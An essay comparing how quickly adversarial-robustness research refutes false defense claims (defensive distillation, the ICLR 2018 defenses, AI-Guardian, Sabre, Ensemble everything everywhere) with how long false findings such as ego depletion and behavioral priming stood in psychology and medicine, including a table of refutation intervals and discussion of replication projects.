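# How fast adversarial robustness research corrects its false claims, compared with psychology and medicine

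## What does it mean for a research field to correct a false claim quickly?

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies how models behave when someone chooses their inputs to make them fail. An adversarial example is an input, usually altered only slightly, that causes a model to give a wrong output. Over the past decade or so, researchers have published many defenses, methods they claim keep a model correct or safe against such inputs, and other researchers have shown many of those claims to be false. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, that most papers proposing one "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

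Adversarial robustness research looks quick to correct false claims compared with psychology and medicine, which have also long struggled with published findings that do not hold up, but whether it is quicker depends on what we time. No published study appears to compare the fields directly, so we have to rely on dated cases, citation studies and replication projects, which measure rather different things.

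### A classifier that tells 3s from 7s

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, one of the simplest image classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. The model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a learned weight, adds up the results and answers "3" or "7" depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. It got 1.6% of the test images wrong. The researchers then raised or lowered every pixel's brightness by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the sign of the pixel's weight to choose the direction that pushed the total towards the wrong answer. The error rate rose to 99%, although a person can still read the altered digits.

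If an image has n pixels and the weights have average size m, changing every pixel by ε shifts the total by ε × m × n, because the small changes all push the total in the same direction. These images have 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.25 the shift is 0.25 × 784 × m, or 196 times the average size of a weight.

The limit of 0.25 per pixel is part of the defense's threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change. The defense claims to hold only within that model. Carlini and colleagues insist that papers state a threat model because nobody can falsify the claim without one. If a paper claims protection against changes of up to 0.25, even very poor performance on images altered by 0.4 does not contradict it. To break a defense is to show, with working attack inputs that stay within the threat model, that it is much weaker than its paper claimed.

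The usual score for a defense is robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended models, defines it as the fraction of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. The 3-versus-7 model has a robust accuracy of exactly 1%, because the attack above is the worst possible one within the limit. Computing the exact figure for deep networks is infeasible, so researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, which is only an upper bound. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network on adversarial examples as a defense, its error under their own attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its robust accuracy was therefore at most 82.1%, and a better attack could show that it was lower. False claims in this field usually arise without fraud or bad luck, because a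 weak attack makes a weak defense look strong.

Sometimes the defense itself weakens the attack. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the list of rates at which the model's output changes as each pixel changes. Suppose a defense, invented here but similar to real ones, rounds every pixel to one of sixteen grey levels before the image reaches the digit classifier. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, a standard attack can't use it, and the measured accuracy rises. But the altered images that fooled the model before barely change when rounded, and they still fool it. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defense stops the usual attacks from finding adversarial examples without removing those examples.

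An adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defense, bypasses the rounding with little difficulty. Since rounding changes each pixel only slightly, the attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) turned this idea into a general method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

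### Reproduction, replication and the two crises

Other sciences check results by reproduction and replication. A reproduction reruns the original data or code to see whether it gives the reported result, while a replication tests the claim again with new data. Usage varies, and *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* found a clear definition of "reproducibility" in only 23 of 49 papers on large checking projects. The difference matters because a correct calculation on an unlucky sample will reproduce but fail to replicate. Reproduction can also fail. *Correction notices in psychology* describes a check of 35 psychology articles with open data, in which Hardwicke and colleagues found 24 with at least one value that they could not reproduce independently. A break is not exactly a reproduction or a replication, because the attacker reruns the original model, often with the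 original code, but on new inputs chosen to make it fail.

The "replication crisis" is the discovery that a large share of published findings fail when someone repeats the work. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* (Pittelkow, Field and colleagues, 2023) lists several possible origins of psychology's crisis, including fraud cases in the Netherlands, published evidence for extra-sensory perception, and papers showing how easily a researcher can steer data towards a wanted result. The Open Science Collaboration then repeated 100 psychology studies and got a statistically significant effect in about 36% of them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which covers psychology, economics and neighbouring fields, put the rate at 49.3% of 164 papers. In laboratory medicine, five of the first 13 completed replications in a cancer biology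 project gave results like the original, according to *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research*. Clinical medicine also refutes claims through medical reversals, in which a better trial finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or is worse.

### Three things to time

Time to refutation is the time from the publication of a false claim to the first public evidence that refutes it. A researcher's private doubts do not count, because they help nobody else. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, asked researchers whether they had lost confidence in their own findings, and concluded that such losses are surprisingly common and rarely made public.

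Uptake is how fully and how quickly researchers and users stop relying on a refuted claim. Recurrence means that new papers repeat an error somebody had already exposed.

A field can do well on one of these and badly on another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, studies in favour of the anti-parasitic drug ivermectin drew worldwide attention. *Is biomedical research self-correcting?* recounts that enthusiasm for the drug persisted after later analysis had shown the studies to be unreliable. The refutation came quickly, while the pandemic was still going on, but its uptake was very poor. The reverse could also happen. A finding could stand for twenty years until a large replication failed, and within a year or two nobody would build on it any more.

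In robustness research, the worry is that similar false claims keep recurring. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper pessimistic about the field's turn to language models, that even robustness to tiny pixel changes remains largely unsolved. They also argue that many defense evaluations still lack rigor, seven years after the guide that set out how to do them. If they are right, the field has been good at refuting particular defenses but keeps producing new ones with similar flaws. Nicholas Carlini co-authored that paper, the guide and the ICLR study, so the three are hardly independent sources. His view presumably comes from having broken many defenses himself.

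The measure that matters depends on its purpose. An engineer choosing a defense this month needs any refutation of it to exist already and be widely known. Someone judging whether the field learns from its mistakes needs to know how often they recur, and can infer very little from a short time to refutation.

### When the clock starts and stops

A machine learning paper becomes public in stages. The authors post a preprint, a version that has not yet been peer reviewed, then a conference accepts the paper, and later the proceedings are published. Suppose a defense is posted as a preprint in January, accepted in May and formally published in July. If a break appears in September, the defense lasted eight, four or two months, depending on the starting date. If the break appears in June, counting from formal publication gives minus one month.

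The ICLR study shows why the choice of date matters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, dates the study by the conference that published it, ICML, which met three months after ICLR. But Athalye and colleagues had posted their preprint in February 2018, before the ICLR meeting where the defenses were to be presented. If we use the ICML date, the defenses stood for three months after their debut, whereas if we use the preprint date, most of them were broken before it.

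Every interval from here on runs from the first public version of a claim to the first public version of its refutation, meaning the preprint where there is one and formal publication otherwise. I start there because other people can rely on a claim, or attack it, once it is public. This choice counts months in which the claim was only an unreviewed draft against a field. It is also somewhat lenient toward older psychology papers, which mostly had no preprint and had often been with a journal for a good while before publication. For example, *Nature* received the 2026 replication paper in March 2025 and published it in April 2026. A thirteen-month difference is enough to decide whether a defense that stood for six months was corrected quickly, though it matters little for a finding that stood for two decades.

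The stopping date is harder to determine outside machine learning. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) show that one original study and one replication, at typical sample sizes, often provide too little information for a definite conclusion, and in practice researchers tend to discard a result after several failed replications. The definition above stops at the first failed replication, so it gives psychology about the shortest defensible correction time.

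### Ten defenses, four breaks

Suppose ten defenses appear on the same day (the numbers are invented). Attackers break four of them, after 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. At 24 months, the other six are still unbroken.

The median time to refutation among the four broken defenses is 4.5 months, halfway between 3 and 6. This makes correction look very fast because it leaves out the other six defenses, which were still unbroken after one year and after two. The median for all ten can't be calculated yet, because fewer than half have been broken. Statisticians call the six unbroken cases censored, meaning that their time to refutation is known only to exceed 24 months.

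The median time to refutation among refuted claims can rise as more time passes. If two of the six claims still standing are refuted at 36 and 48 months, this median doubles to 9 months. The median for all ten claims can then be calculated too, because more than half have been refuted, and it is 42 months. A young field will nearly always look quick when only refuted claims are counted, because its slow refutations have not happened yet.

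The dates of the breaks also don't show how many of the six survivors were tested. If all six withstood a serious adaptive attack, 40% of the tested claims were false. If one withstood an attack and nobody tried the other five, attackers tested five defenses and broke four, so the failure rate among tested claims is 80%. The break dates are identical in both cases. More generally, the rate at which claims fall is the rate at which people test them multiplied by the share of tests that refute the claim. Out of a hundred new claims, four will fall in the first month if researchers test five and refute 80% of those, and four will also fall if they test twenty and refute 20%. From break dates alone, we cannot distinguish a field with many false claims and few testers from a fairly sound one under constant attack.

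### Who gets tested

In robustness research, the second possibility, that many survivors are simply untested, is a real one. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) wanted a large collection of defenses on which to test whether language models could break them automatically. They searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that might propose a defense, a count that deliberately allows false positives. They narrowed these to 211 that certainly did, had public code and differed enough from one another to be worth attacking separately. With a few hours' work on each, they got 46 to run. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. Code that will not run is no evidence against a paper, as they stress, but it does make the defense hard to test.

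By comparison, they count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Dividing thirty by 1,652 does not show that 98% of defenses work. We also can't assume that the rest are all false, or that each needs its own refutation, since many are small variations on one training method and an attack on one would probably work on the others.

Carlini and colleagues also note that academics do not usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attack papers break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. The date on which a defense is broken therefore depends partly on when someone writes the next such paper and whether that paper includes it. This affects the ICLR study less than most, because it covered all the conference's accepted defenses except those with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only to resist attackers without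 access to the model. Its result of seven failures out of nine is therefore a failure rate among comparable claims, although only among claims good enough to get into a leading conference.

Psychologists test an even smaller share of their literature. Hüffmeier and Kühner (2024), in *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting*, cite an estimate that 1.07% of published psychology studies are replications, and note that the targets are often highly cited findings. Pittelkow and colleagues call the selection haphazard and say that one motive for replicating a finding is doubt about it. *Psychology, replication & beyond* adds that replicators have chosen unexpected and newsworthy results, mostly in social and cognitive psychology, where a study may need little more than an online questionnaire. Selecting doubtful findings raises the rate of failed replications.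 The focus on famous findings probably also shortens the measured delay before correction, because obscure false findings can go uncorrected indefinitely and their delays are then never recorded.

Even when papers are sampled at random, the ones that get replicated may not be representative. The 2026 replication project drew its papers at random from 54 journals, but researchers could attempt only the replications they had the means and expertise to do. Psychology made up 24.4% of the 3,900 sampled papers but 35.4% of the 164 with a completed replication. In cancer biology, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that practical barriers hindered the replications and that the team does not know whether those barriers biased the results, or in which direction.

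Projects of this kind also affect the measured delay because they test old papers. The 2026 project tested papers published between 2009 and 2018, so any claim it was the first to refute had gone unrefuted for at least seven years, even if it could easily have been refuted in its first month.

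## How soon after publication were false robustness claims refuted?

Most of the false robustness claims with known dates were refuted within a year of publication, several of them before the conference that had accepted the paper took place. There are few cases, and they are far from a random sample. All but one concern image classifiers, and Nicholas Carlini took part in every refutation.

### Eight months of defensive distillation

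Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues posted *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* in November 2015, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted it for 2016. They reported that their method, defensive distillation, cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

A classifier gives each class a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In defensive distillation, researchers train a first network with its scores divided by a number T before softmax, then train a second network, with its scores divided in the same way, to imitate the first one's probabilities. The division is removed when the second network is used, so its raw scores are roughly T times larger than normal and it becomes extremely confident. In *Defensive Distillation is Not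 Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that with T = 100 the average combined size of a network's scores rose from 5.8 to 482.

Their short paper, posted in July 2016, showed that the inflated scores disrupted the attack without making the network any safer. Papernot's team had used an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most help the attacker's target class. It ranked pixels by their effect on the raw scores and gave equal weight to a change in any class's score. But if a class's score rises from −100 to −90, its probability is still practically zero, whereas if the leading class drops from 10 to 0, the network's answer may well change. Inflating the scores makes this error much worse, so the attack changes pixels that hardly matter.

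Carlini and Wagner refuted the claim eight months after it was published. They modified the old attack by dividing the scores by T again, following the probabilities instead of the raw scores, and simplifying how it ranks pixels. Against a distilled network, the old attack had turned a digit into a class of the attacker's choosing 0.45% of the time. The modified attack did so 96.4% of the time, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, although they admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

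On 19 July, days after the break, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, the attack that fooled the classifier of 3s and 7s. The break used a different attack, so this result doesn't contradict it. In August Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed up with three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. By May 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) had proposed a repaired version and conceded that the original "can now be evaded".

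### Whole groups of defenses

One well-known defense is a poor guide to how many other claims were false. Three later studies attacked groups of defenses, but their failure rates are not directly comparable because the researchers chose the groups differently.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors, which try to recognise an adversarial example and reject it instead of classifying it correctly. The ten came from the first seven papers on the idea, all published within about the preceding year. All ten failed. Carlini and Wagner took the first papers to appear, whatever their apparent quality, so this result is close to a true failure rate for detectors at the time. Six worked much less well than believed even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. Against an attacker who knew everything about it, five added no protection,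 three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of these detectors caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits made by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the detector and the classifier together and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. The detector had learned to recognise what one attack produced, so an attacker who knew about it could make examples it missed.

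The ICLR 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also covered nearly a complete set, and seven of its nine defenses fell. How far they fell varied a good deal:

- PixelDefend cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it. Its robust accuracy went from a claimed 46% to 9%.
- Another defense randomly resizes and pads each image. Its inventors had dismissed an attack covering many random choices as computationally "impossible". The attackers averaged the gradient over those choices, and accuracy went from 32.8% to zero.
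- Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, the practice of training a network on adversarial examples, it had claimed 80%. It kept 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone.
- Defense-GAN, the partial break, still resisted more than half of the attempts, since the attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

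By 2020, researchers proposing defenses had largely accepted that they should try adaptive attacks on their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share who tried such attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They then broke all thirteen defenses they tested. One of these, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that even a tiny change to the image makes the output jump. Another, Temporal Dependency, protects speech recognition and is the only case here that doesn't involve images.

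All thirteen had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas, and skipped a defense if they believed it would fail in the same situations as one already on the list, which suggests that they expected their picks to fail. They reported every defense they had initially selected, so they weren't hiding unsuccessful attacks. Still, thirteen out of thirteen is a weaker basis for a general failure rate than the two earlier counts. It is strong evidence that the individual claims were false. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team beforehand, and all acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which didn't reply.

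The thirteen defenses went unrefuted for very different lengths of time. Five were from ICLR 2020 papers, and the attacks appeared in February 2020, before that conference met. The oldest, built on the sparse Fourier transform, dates from 2018, so it went unrefuted for at least thirteen months. ME-Net, which deletes parts of an image and reconstructs them, was refuted nine months after its May 2019 preprint.

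### AI-Guardian and Sabre

The defense AI-Guardian appeared at IEEE S&P in May 2023. It stamps a secret pattern onto each image, which makes the network answer with a scrambled label, and then unscrambles the label. An attacker can study the unprotected network and send images to the protected one, but supposedly can't do much without the secret.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the secret piece by piece. He found the pixels under the stamp by changing one pixel at a time and noting which changes left the output exactly the same. He worked out the scrambling by seeing which wrong label was easiest to produce for each class, and then searched for a pattern that reproduced the protected network's outputs. He could then force a label of his choice on 92% of images, against a claimed robustness of 98%. GPT-4, a language model, wrote all the attack code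 under his direction. His paper came out in July, about two months after the conference, and AI-Guardian's developers acknowledged that the attack worked.

A year later the same conference accepted Sabre, a defense by Diallo and Patras (2024) that filters images to remove adversarial noise. Its refutation was much messier. The fullest account is *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, a blog post by the attacker, Carlini (2024), which mostly summarizes Diallo and Patras's replies instead of quoting them.

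Some of the reported accuracies were mathematically impossible, so Carlini looked at the code behind them. The original evaluation of Sabre used an attack that replaced the gradient of the filtering step with an approximation. This helps when a step has no useful gradient, as with rounding, but here it kept the attack from using the real gradient. Carlini edited one line to remove the approximation, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

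The authors replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new version with a component that the paper did not describe. They considered the component too minor to be a fundamental part of the method, and said that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that if the component was unnecessary, the defense was insecure without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. The objection seems right to me, but the refutation didn't depend on it, because the new component had its own bug. It rounded the image, and this time the test attack lacked the approximation it needed. Carlini again changed one line and broke the defense a second time.

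The authors then told Carlini that this fix was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. He asked for the code or a description, sending six emails over six weeks, but got neither. He then contacted the conference's program chairs and exchanged several messages with them, also without result. On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, he made both breaks public.

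In late May the authors sent him new code with far more extensive changes, which the paper again did not describe. He disabled one line of the code and broke the defense a third time.

Carlini must have had his first two attacks by late March, since he sent the second to Sabre's authors six weeks before he published. During those six weeks, the refutation could not help anyone who might have relied on Sabre. Contacting authors first is a reasonable courtesy and can catch mistakes in an attack, but it lengthens the time to refutation, especially when authors are slow to answer.

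### A refutation that needed correcting

Attackers make mistakes too. In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan posted *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defense that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. In November Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Florian Tramèr published an attack on it. Fort then found a bug in the attack code. The attack ran in stages and applied the limit on pixel changes to each stage separately, so the final images could differ from the originals by ten times as much as the threat model allowed.

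*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrected the bug, thanked Fort, and added results from a second team that had been evaluating the defense at the same time. Under the proper limit, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each figure comes from only 100 test images, but the drops are too large for the small sample to matter much.

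Successive attacks showed that little of the original 62% accuracy was real. A standard attack with 500 steps lowered it to 54%. The attackers then replaced the defense's unusual voting rule, which was masking the gradient, with a plain average. Adversarial images made for this simplified network lowered the real network's accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over the defense's random noise lowered it to 28%, and further adjustments, including more steps and a different measure of success, lowered it to 11%.

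The defense's robustness claim was wrong by a wide margin even after the correction, but the November attack did not validly refute it because the attack exceeded the limit. Strictly, the time to refutation should run until the first attack that respected the limit, so it was at least three months. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program to avoid repeating the mistake.

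### The dates together

The intervals in the table start at the date of the first public version, where that date is known. AI-Guardian's interval starts at its conference, and Sabre's starts at the latest date its code could have been released.

| Defense | First public | Accepted at | Break public | Interval | Claimed | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | IEEE S&P 2016 | July 2016 | 8 months | Attack succeeds under 0.5% of the time | Attack succeeds 96.4% of the time |
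| Ten detectors | Within about a year before the study | Various | 2017 | Up to about a year | Adversarial images detectable | All ten evaded |
| Seven ICLR 2018 defenses | Before February 2018 | ICLR 2018 | February 2018 | Ended before the conference | 46% (PixelDefend) | 9% (PixelDefend) |
| Thirteen defenses | 2018 onwards | ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS | February 2020 | 9 months (ME-Net); at least 13 (sparse Fourier) | Various | All well below the claim |
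| AI-Guardian | May 2023 | IEEE S&P 2023 | July 2023 | 2 months | 98% | 8% |
| Sabre | By late March 2024 | IEEE S&P 2024 | 6 May 2024 | At least 6 weeks | Over 60% (MNIST) | 0% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | August 2024 | Preprint | November 2024, later corrected | At least 3 months | 62% (CIFAR-10) | 11% (CIFAR-10) |

Six of the defenses have individual intervals between publication and refutation, ranging from about six weeks for Sabre to at least thirteen months for the sparse Fourier defense. The median is five and a half months. No published source gives this median, which is calculated from the dates above. The sample is selected and includes only claims that turned out to be false.

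The median also depends heavily on one case. Without the sparse Fourier defense, the median of the other five is three months. Some of the six intervals are minimums, so the true median could be higher. I would trust the order of magnitude, since the ten detectors and the ICLR defenses fit it too, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish three months from six.

### The same few attackers

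Carlini wrote or co-wrote every break in the table. David Wagner co-wrote the attacks on distillation, the detectors and the ICLR defenses, and Tramèr co-wrote those on the thirteen defenses and *Ensemble everything everywhere*. In his post on Sabre, Carlini says he has broken over thirty published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. His team later counted "over thirty" peer-reviewed defenses that analysis had shown to be ineffective. If the two counts cover roughly the same defenses, he contributed to most of the known refutations.

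The intervals therefore partly measure how soon one busy researcher, Carlini, examined a paper. He estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could do this work, and he finds it strange that dozens of them aren't racing to break the defenses that the best conferences accept. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks an adversarial example defense from a top security conference before he does. A second team, Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, also evaluated *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which is evidence that a prominent false claim can attract other capable attackers, though there may be nobody else to test an obscure defense.

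His choice of targets also favours short intervals, as the focus on famous findings probably does in psychology. He says hundreds of defenses are published each year, and he picked AI-Guardian because a top conference had accepted it and it was "obviously insecure".

Carlini and his collaborators wrote much of the commentary on how long defenses last, and the general claim that most are "quickly broken" rests largely on their work. In his paper on AI-Guardian, Carlini supports the statement that defending against adversarial examples is hard by citing a personal communication with the first author of an earlier attack paper, who is Carlini himself. This is presumably a joke. The individual breaks don't depend on his word in the same way, and several researchers acknowledged that their defenses had been broken.

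### Defenses that held up

The two defenses whose claims held up in the ICLR 2018 study were both forms of adversarial training. The paper on one of them, cascade adversarial training, had tested it properly with a strong attack and reported only 16% robust accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.015, so there was little to refute. Standard adversarial training keeps over 70% at that limit. Its reported figure also held up, although attacks at twice the limit make it misclassify about half of the images in CIFAR-10.

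Zhang and colleagues name two further approaches. Certification computes a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and if the mathematics is right, no attack within the threat model can push accuracy below it. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, often about a thousand, and combines the network's answers into a guarantee that holds with high probability. The guarantees cover only changes of the stated kind and size, and smoothing takes a lot of computation because the network has to process every copy. Like adversarial training, both approaches also tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

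Although these claims have survived, the underlying problem remains. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled current commercial models with basic techniques more than a decade old, and they call visual robustness "still largely unsolved".

Researchers have also been too pessimistic. According to Zhang and colleagues, some tried the ideas behind adversarial training and wrongly dismissed them before later work revived them. A count of broken defenses misses such errors because it includes only claims that were too optimistic.

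## How long did false findings stand in psychology and medicine?

Well-known false findings in psychology and medicine usually stood for years, and often for more than a decade, before anyone published a test that contradicted them. But psychologists took only about a year to refute a claim that people can see the future, and doctors exposed a COVID-19 paper in six days.

The best overall figure for psychology is a gap of about ten years between a paper's publication and its failed replication. It comes from *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), which collected 228 papers, dating from 1978 to 2021, that had failed to replicate. The study tested whether other researchers then cited these papers less, and found that citations fell by about 14%. To illustrate the result, Clark and colleagues use a 2007 paper whose failed replication came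 out in 2017, which they call roughly the average paper in their data.

That average could be off in either direction. Clark and colleagues' literature search covered only failed replications from 2012 onwards, so a finding published in 1990 and refuted in 1992 could not enter the sample, which makes the delay look longer. But a paper from 2018 could enter only if it was refuted within about three years, which makes the delay look shorter. Large replication projects, whose organizers choose how old the tested papers are, supplied 154 of the failures, and a Google Scholar search supplied 120, with some overlap. Clark and colleagues also excluded one paper that was 32 years older than any other. It must have appeared in 1946, more than sixty years before the failed replication that brought it into their collection.

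### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just resisted a temptation have less willpower left for the next task. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues proposed it in *Ego Depletion* (1998). In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of chocolate cookies and radishes. Some could eat the chocolate, while others had to eat only radishes. They all then worked on an unsolvable puzzle. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for the chocolate eaters and 21 for students who had seen no food.

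Other psychologists built on this result for over a decade, and the evidence came to look overwhelming. *Ego Depletion and the Strength Model of Self-Control* (Hagger, Wood and colleagues, 2010) pooled 198 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.62, which is fairly large for psychology. Here d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation within a group.

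Published studies can average that much even if the effect is tiny or absent. With n people in each of two groups, a result counts as statistically significant when d exceeds roughly 2 × √(2/n). For groups of 20, the threshold is about 0.63. If journals print mostly significant results, small studies of a nonexistent effect enter the literature only when d exceeds 0.63, and the published average is at least that high. Chance alone would produce such a result in the expected direction in only about one in forty studies, so unpublished failures can hardly be the whole explanation. Researchers can raise that rate considerably by trying several outcome measures or several rules for excluding participants.

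In *Publication Bias and the Limited Strength Model of Self-Control* (2014), Carter and McCullough reanalysed the pooled tests of self-control depletion and found that small studies had tended to report bigger effects than large ones. They fitted a line relating each study's effect to its margin of error, then extended the line to a margin of zero, which corresponds to an infinitely large study. With one version of this correction, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Later that year, sixteen years after the original claim, Xu, Demos and colleagues published *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control*, one of the first papers to report directly that the effect had not appeared.

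The first large test was *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), in which Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues coordinated 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. They fixed the method and analysis before collecting any data. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a key whenever a word contained the letter e, but those in the depletion group had to avoid pressing it if the e was close to another vowel. Everyone then took a second test of concentration. The average effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

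Baumeister objected that the letter task was a poor way to deplete willpower. His long-standing collaborator Kathleen Vohs then led another test at 36 laboratories, using two procedures that specialists considered representative of the research. It found d = 0.06, again too small to distinguish from zero. The results appeared in 2021, 23 years after the radish experiment. A smaller project at twelve laboratories did report an effect of about 0.1 that year, so some ego depletion may exist, but it would be a small fraction of what the 2010 review found.

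### Slow walking, and a fast exception

In *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996), Bargh, Chen and Burrows asked students to rearrange scrambled words into sentences. For half of them, the words included some that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle". As each student left, an assistant secretly timed their walk down a corridor just under ten metres long. Students who had seen the old-age words took about 8.3 seconds and the others about 7.3. A second run gave nearly the same difference. Each run had only 30 students, but the study became one of the best-known demonstrations of priming, the idea that a cue people barely notice can change what they do.

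No one published a doubt about the walking result for fifteen years. In September 2011, Pashler, Harris and Coburn posted a failed attempt on PsychFileDrawer, a website for replications that might otherwise have gone unpublished. In January 2012, Doyen, Klein and colleagues' paper *Behavioral Priming* reported the first well-known failure. The researchers timed 120 students with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch and found that the words made no difference. In a second experiment, they told half of the experimenters to expect slow walking from the primed students and the other half to expect the opposite. Primed students walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected it, so the experimenters had probably influenced the students without meaning to.

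Nobody appears to have repeated the walking experiment on the scale of the ego depletion projects. The nearest equivalent is a 2018 test of a related claim published 20 years earlier, that people answer more trivia questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues pooled results from 4,493 participants in 23 laboratories and found that the two groups' scores differed by 0.14 percentage points.

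Psychologists can be much quicker. In 2011 Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist, published evidence for precognition, the ability to sense future events. The evidence came from nine experiments, by the count in *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*. According to *Statistical Assumptions and Reproducibility in Psychology*, several researchers repeated his work in 2012 without getting his results. The delay was even shorter if we count from first public versions, as with the defenses, because one team posted a failed replication as a working paper in the autumn of 2010, while Bem's article was circulating as a manuscript.

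Bem's experiments were about as easy to repeat as Bargh's. Bem's needed a computer and some students, and Bargh's a corridor and a stopwatch. But Bargh's slow-walking result fitted what many psychologists already thought about the unconscious, whereas almost nobody believed Bem's. Even so, the journal that had published Bem rejected one of the failed replications without review, on the grounds that it did not publish replications.

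### Two projects that tested old papers

Ego depletion and priming are famous partly because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often findings fail. Replication projects that draw their studies from a defined set of papers give a better estimate, but they are less useful for measuring how long false findings stand.

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, started the first of these projects in November 2011 and published the results in August 2015 as *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. It repeated 100 studies from 2008 issues of three leading journals, using the original materials where it could get them. *Good science is reproducible science*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, describes the selection as quasi-random, because the organisers had to match each study with a team that had the right interests and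 expertise.

Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the replications, and the replications' effects were on average half as large. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* gives the replications' average power as 0.92, meaning that a replication would have detected an effect of the reported size about 92% of the time. If all 97 positive results had been real and correctly measured, about 89 should have been significant again, so chance can't account for much of the shortfall. The share that counts as replicated ranges from 36% to 68%, depending on the definition. The highest figure comes from combining each replication with its original, so it counts the original result as evidence for itself.

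The replications appeared about seven years after the original papers. The gap is nearly the same for all the failures because the organisers chose papers from a single year of journals. If they had chosen 1998, the gap would have been seventeen years. It does show that dozens of doubtful findings in three leading journals could go about seven years without a prominent challenge.

The second project, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), covered more fields and a decade of papers. It produced the 2026 replication paper discussed earlier, in which Tyner and 291 co-authors tested 274 findings from 164 papers. *Should We Trust Social Science Research?*, an essay by the psychologist Stewart-Williams, reports that the replications had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. About 55% of the findings replicated. The 49% given earlier is the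 rate per paper, which counts each paper once, however many of its findings the team tested.

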